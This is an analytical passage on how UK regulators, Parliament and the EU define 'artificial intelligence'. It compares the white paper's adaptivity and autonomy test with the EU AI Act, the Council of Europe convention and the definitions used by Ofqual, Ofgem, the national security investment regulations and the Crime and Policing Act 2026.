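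One duty depends only on whether a system meets the definition. Under Article 4, companies that provide or deploy any AI system must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff. The Omnibus softened this duty, and companies need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. But a lender still has to decide whether its regression is AI to know whether the duty applies, and the Commission's remark about the vast majority of systems does not account for this.

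General-purpose AI models are a larger exception to the focus on use. The Act regulates them in a separate chapter, and their developers have duties before anyone has chosen a use for the models. The UK framework has no equivalent.

### Certainty, flexibility and trade

The best argument for the EU's design is that one binding text applies in every member state and one court can settle disputes about it. A French lender and a Polish one should eventually get the same answer about the same model. UK policy offers no such assurance. Still, the regression example shows that a statutory definition can leave it unclear for years whether a common product counts as AI, and this uncertainty matters more in the EU because legal duties depend on the answer.

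The comparison on flexibility has changed since 2022. When EU legislators dropped the annex of techniques, they also dropped the Commission's power to update it, so changing the definition in Article 3(1) now requires an amending law. This makes the final definition harder to change than the draft the UK criticised, but it is also much more general, so it may need fewer changes. The Council of Europe's *Background and context* says that open definitions in general can capture systems beyond the state of the art when they were written.

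The EU also has guidelines on its definition that officials can revise quickly. In *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*, the European Commission promised to update them in light of practical experience and new uses. This resembles the UK's plan for regulators to refine their own definitions, except that the Commission has to stay within the words of the Act.

Legislators have also been able to amend the Act itself. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It revised the definition of a "safety component" and added definitions for two sizes of company, but left the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) unchanged. Legislators made these changes more than a year after the complaints about the guidelines, so keeping the definition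 is some evidence that they found it acceptable, though the deadlines were more urgent.

The UK has least freedom to set its own definition of AI when it comes to trade with the EU. The Act applies to providers who put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, and to foreign providers and deployers when a system's output is used in the Union. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the latest amendments kept this rule. A British company that scores loan applicants for a bank in Dublin must therefore work out whether its model meets the definition in Article 3(1), regardless of how UK policy classifies it.

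This is an argument for the UK to adopt the EU definition, so that exporters have one test to apply. It is not very strong for now, because an exporter can ignore the two characteristics and do only the EU analysis, and a firm that sells only in the UK does not need to do the EU analysis. The argument would become much stronger if Parliament attached duties to a definition that differed from the EU's. Exporters would then have to classify each product twice, and the two answers could well conflict for an expert system.

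### The Council of Europe convention

The UK has signed a treaty whose definition of AI is closer to the EU's than to the UK's own. The treaty is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation that includes the UK and is separate from the EU. The convention's definition closely follows the OECD's and centres on inference, with a separate sentence on how systems vary in autonomy and adaptiveness.

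The UK signed the convention on the first day but had not ratified it by late October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, so its obligations do not yet bind the UK. The EU ratified it in May 2026 and is the only party in the database to have done so. The EU also declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act.

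If the UK ratified as well, it could probably keep the two characteristics as domestic policy. But its laws and other measures would have to apply to every system the convention covers, which may include expert systems that nobody trained.

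## How UK regulators and Parliament have defined AI in practice

In the white paper, the government promised to monitor how regulators interpreted adaptivity and autonomy and to look for conflicts between their definitions. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) does not appear to have published any results. Its best chance to collect the definitions came in February 2024, when ministers asked 13 regulators and the Office for Product Safety and Standards to publish updates on their approach to AI by 30 April. DSIT suggested that each update cover the steps the regulator was taking, the AI risks in its field, its current capability and its plans for the next year, but did not ask for a definition of AI.

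DSIT's *Implementing the UK's AI regulatory principles* (2024), published as guidance on 6 February, encouraged regulators to agree on what each of the five principles meant, or to explain why their readings differed, but did not ask them to do the same for the definition of AI. Regulators were free to ignore the guidance. The department also accepted that parts of it might not suit regulators with a "technology agnostic" approach, whose rules stay the same whatever technology a firm uses. It planned a fuller version by summer 2024, but the Conservative government that had designed the framework lost the general election in July.

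### Two wordings on the same day

The guidance kept the white paper's definition of AI, and the department added that this covers AI agents, frontier AI and narrow AI, which performs one task or a few, such as playing chess. For more detail, the department referred readers to its response to the white paper consultation, which was published the same day and whose glossary uses different wording.

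In that glossary, a system is adaptive if it can find patterns and reach decisions "in ways not directly envisioned by human programmers". The entry does not mention training. The white paper described unforeseen kinds of inference as something that trained systems *often* develop, but the glossary makes them the only test for adaptivity. A computer sets the weights in the credit-scoring regression, but programmers chose which facts it would use and how it would combine them, so it is hard to argue that it decides in a way they did not envision. The regression was probably in scope in 2023 but would probably be out of scope under the glossary.

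A definition that leaves out training might also cover software that was never trained. An expert system with hundreds of interacting rules can reach a conclusion that nobody who wrote the rules foresaw. Whether the definition covers such a system depends on whether "ways" refers to its method, which they did foresee, or to its result.

The glossary entry for "autonomous" covers operating and taking actions as well as making decisions, and it refers to a lack of "oversight" where the 2023 wording referred to a lack of "ongoing control". Someone who watches an AI agent's log and can stop the agent has oversight of it without controlling each step. Read literally, the entry would exclude a well-supervised agent that the 2023 wording included. The department is unlikely to have meant this, since the same glossary describes AI agents as "autonomous AI systems".

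Glossaries usually simplify, and these changes may be accidental. But two regulators could both have followed the government and still counted different systems as AI, if one took its definition from the glossary and the other from the guidance.

### Why duties on developers need another definition

In 2024 the department still held that regulators should deal with the large majority of AI systems according to their use, but it accepted that the most powerful general-purpose models challenge this approach. Many products can run on the same model, so one flaw may cause harm in several sectors at once, and no single regulator's remit fully covers the model. Existing rules also tend to bind the organisation that deploys a system, which may be unable to find or fix a flaw in the model.

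The department illustrated this with a fictional accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, which buys a recruitment tool from another company. The tool rejects a well-qualified applicant, and an investigation finds that it discriminates. Its developer had built it on a foundation model (a large model that others can adapt for many tasks). A company outside the UK had trained that model on biased employment data. Under equality law, the accountancy firm would usually be liable, although it knows least about the cause.

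A law that binds developers has to distinguish a frontier model from a spam filter. Adaptivity and autonomy cannot identify which companies should have duties under such a law, because both systems have these characteristics.

The department therefore sorted the most powerful systems into three categories by capability and breadth. *Highly capable general-purpose AI* performs many kinds of task at least as well as the most advanced current models. *Highly capable narrow AI* does so within one field, such as biology. The third category was AI agents. The department proposed to concentrate on developers of general-purpose systems because existing regulators were more likely to cover narrow ones.

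These categories are much closer to what a law on developers would need, but they are not yet precise enough. The standard of "today's most advanced models" changes as newer models are released, so a model that meets it in January may fall short by December without having changed. Developers also need to know before release whether a duty applies to them, but the department noted that they do not always know a model's capabilities until they test it.

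### What the regulators did

The UK government's *Regulators' strategic approaches to AI* (2024) contains 13 responses. One came from Ofqual (2024), the regulator of qualifications in England. Ofqual adopted the terms adaptivity and autonomy and credited the white paper, but defined them by conditions that the white paper does not require. It considers AI tools adaptive if they go beyond the purpose "for which they were initially designed", and autonomous if they can make decisions with no human in the process.

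Ofqual was worried that people would mistake ordinary statistical software for AI. As an example of a system that is not AI, it gave marking software that must follow a scheme set by human experts. The white paper would exclude that system too, since nobody trained it. The two definitions differ on a neural network trained on thousands of marked essays and used only to mark more essays. The network is adaptive under the white paper's definition but not under Ofqual's, because it never departs from its original purpose. If an examiner confirms every mark, it is not autonomous under Ofqual's definition either.

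Ofqual did not apply its definition consistently. In the same document it saw opportunities for AI to "complement and quality assure human marking", although a human is still involved when a tool assists a marker. It had also told exam boards in September 2023 that they could not use AI as the sole marker of students' work. An exam board might have argued that this ban did not cover its essay-marking tool because the tool was not adaptive, but Ofqual separately required human judgement in marking decisions. Ofqual replaced the document on 16 July 2026, and the summary on its publication page no longer mentions the white paper.

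The energy regulator, Ofgem, used a different definition. The draft guidance for its *AI in the energy sector guidance consultation* (2025) defined AI as computer systems that can perform "tasks usually requiring human intelligence", such as recognising speech or translating. Some of the 42 respondents objected that this was vague and could include things that are not AI. Ofgem replied that it had "fully addressed" their concerns by revising the guidance. But the final version, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2025), keeps the draft's definition, now attributed to the National Cyber Security Centre.

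The second edition, Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026), keeps the definition and describes how AI differs from other software. In Ofgem's view, nobody can fully test or explain an AI system, possibly because it depends on training data, its task is complex or its possible inputs are so varied. Other software has well-defined tasks and does not depend on training. This description comes close to adaptivity without using the word, and it does not involve autonomy.

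Ofgem's distinction between AI and other software works well for neural networks, one of its own examples, but poorly for a regression that forecasts electricity demand. The regression depends on training data, as AI does, yet an engineer can explain it completely, as with other software. Even so, Ofgem's definition is unlikely to burden an energy company much, because the guidance sets out good practice and supplements existing licence conditions.

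The UK government used a third definition in a call for evidence on AI in the energy system. Its wording, like the OECD's, centred on inference, and the government chose a broad definition to keep a wide range of processes in scope. An energy company could therefore encounter different definitions from its regulator, in the call for evidence and in the white paper.

Other regulators have regulated AI without a general definition of it. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency's *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* (2024) treats AI as a subset of software. The agency's powers depend on the legal definition of a medical device, which is based on whether the manufacturer intends the product for a medical purpose. A symptom checker is therefore within its remit whether a developer trained it or a doctor wrote every rule. When the agency needed to be more specific,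 it used a narrower technical term. For example, it worked with the US and Canadian regulators on principles for managing changes to *machine learning-enabled* devices, whose models may change after release.

Financial firms preferred this approach. In an October 2023 feedback statement on the Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's joint discussion paper about AI, most respondents on this point saw little use in a regulatory definition. They argued that a definition would soon be outdated, might be too broad or too narrow, and would conflict with the authorities' technology-neutral approach. Firms have an interest in avoiding new rules, but the argument is sound for the credit-scoring regression, because a lender must treat borrowers fairly whether or not its formula counts as AI. The rail regulator's 2026 AI action plan does not define AI either.

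### The data protection regulator's code

Regulations that took effect on 12 May 2026 require the Information Commissioner to write a code of practice, which will have legal weight, on using personal data in AI and automated decision-making. The regulations define automated decision-making by reference to data protection law but do not define AI, so the Information Commissioner's Office will soon have to decide how widely the code applies.

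The minister responsible, Ian Murray, explained this in a letter to a Commons committee, writing that there was "no single agreed upon definition of AI" and that the regulator could use its discretion about what to include (quoted in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data*, 2026). His answer keeps the 2022 policy of leaving detailed definitions to regulators, but without the common description meant to guide them. Murray could have referred the regulator to adaptivity and autonomy as a starting point, and his explanation suggests that the government no longer treated them as an agreed definition.

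The law firm Arnold & Porter expects the ICO's AI code in 2027, with the same status as existing statutory codes (*The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code*, 2026). Courts would have to take it into account in relevant cases, as would the ICO when enforcing the law. But the code will not create new duties, and companies' existing duties depend on what they do with personal data rather than on whether their software is AI.

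Including automated decision-making can also cover hand-written rules, which the adaptivity and autonomy criteria leave out. A private lender that rejects applicants by a fixed formula, with no meaningful human involvement, makes automated decisions even if its formula is not AI. Arnold & Porter note that people affected by such decisions have the right to receive information, obtain human review and challenge the decision.

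It will probably be harder to decide how much human involvement is enough. In its draft guidance, the regulator expects someone to actively review a decision before it takes effect, rather than just sign it off. Its research on recruitment found that many employers were probably making solely automated decisions, and that several did not realise or acknowledge it. A definition of AI would not have helped them, because they were mistaken about the role their own staff played.

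### Whether the feared inconsistency appeared

Regulators' definitions diverged. Ofqual narrowed both characteristics, Ofgem left them out of its definition, and other regulators wrote no general definition. These differences can change whether a real type of product counts as AI. The essay marker is AI under the white paper and probably AI for Ofgem's purposes, since marking essays normally requires human intelligence, but it is not AI under Ofqual's 2024 wording.

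There is much less evidence that these differing definitions have harmed anyone. Ofgem's respondents complained that its definition was vague, not that it conflicted with another regulator's. A company can usually work with two definitions of AI if neither changes its duties, and most of the regulators' rules cover medical devices, personal data or fair treatment of customers, whatever technology is used. Ofqual's ban on using AI as the sole marker comes closest to an exception.

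This is only moderately reassuring. Firms may have little reason to complain about guidance they can ignore, and the government has not published a comparison that would reveal less obvious problems. The result is also due more to older law than to adaptivity and autonomy, which did not produce a common understanding even when a regulator quoted them.

### Where Parliament needed a definition

UK law already defined AI for particular purposes before the 2022 policy paper. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, buyers must notify the government before they acquire certain stakes in companies in sensitive fields, including AI. A buyer that completes such a deal without approval commits an offence, and the deal is void, so buyers need to know whether a target company counts as an AI company under the law.

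Regulations made under the Act in 2021 define AI as technology that enables people to program or train a device or software to achieve a specific objective by perceiving environments through data, interpreting data using automated processing "designed to approximate cognitive abilities", and making recommendations, predictions or decisions. "Program or train" is broader than adaptivity because it can include an expert system whose rules people wrote by hand.

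That breadth is tolerable because the regulations also narrow the scope by use. They cover companies that work on AI for identifying or tracking objects, people or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. A company that develops only the credit-scoring regression would probably fall outside them, even if the regression met the general definition. Schuett recommended this combination of technology and use.

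Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, reused the general definition in his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which he introduced in 2023 and again in 2025. He added that AI includes generative AI but left out the list of three uses that had narrowed the original test. His version of the definition would have determined the scope of duties across the whole economy. Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI would have needed a designated AI officer, including a small shop with a customer-service chatbot.

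Neither version of the bill became law. It would also have created an AI Authority, which peers still disagree about. In a debate that Holmes secured in June 2026, the former Conservative minister Lord Harper opposed a single AI regulator and wanted existing regulators to apply common principles (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, takes two approaches, one of which is to define AI services by what they produce. Ofcom, the communications regulator, had confirmed that the Online Safety Act did not cover some chatbots. According to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), the Act did not cover a chatbot if its users could interact only with it, it did not search multiple websites or databases, and it did not generate pornographic content. Ministers can now extend the Online Safety Act to deal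 with illegal AI-generated content and the use of "AI services" to commit or assist serious offences. Osborne Clarke describes AI services as internet services that can produce AI-generated content, wholly or in part.

This description does not depend on whether a service is adaptive or autonomous. It covers a chatbot that runs on a language model but probably not the credit-scoring regression, since a score is not content in the ordinary sense. The words "in part" make the description very broad, and it could include an online word processor with a button that drafts paragraphs. In *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, Stephenson Harwood also expects the power to cover a much wider range of chatbots, with penalties of up to 10% of global revenue for breaching the online safety rules. For now Parliament has only given ministers a power, so they can still choose a narrower group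 when they write the duties.

The other approach avoids defining AI. The Act makes it an offence to make, possess or supply tools for generating child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images of real people. Osborne Clarke reports that the offence for child sexual abuse images covers a "thing" made or adapted for creating them. The offence for fake intimate images covers programs, services and "information in electronic form" used to create them. This last phrase appears broad enough to cover the file that stores a trained model. Prosecutors can therefore focus on what a tool is for, without having to prove that it learned from data or acted without human control.

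### The position in December 2026

The UK still has no general AI law. In 2024 the Conservative government wrote that every country would eventually need to legislate, once it understood the risks better. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its legislative programme, the new Labour government promised to seek requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but the King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill. In August, Figueiredo (2026), in *UK privacy regulator eyes bigger AI role with statutory code, sandbox*, expected no broad AI regulation soon, and in early December the government still had no timetable for a bill.

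The next definitions with practical consequences are therefore likely to come from the Information Commissioner's code in 2027, or from ministers if they use their new power over AI services. Neither has to define AI by adaptivity and autonomy. A law on the most powerful models would need another definition, probably based on capability, and the government has not published a draft.
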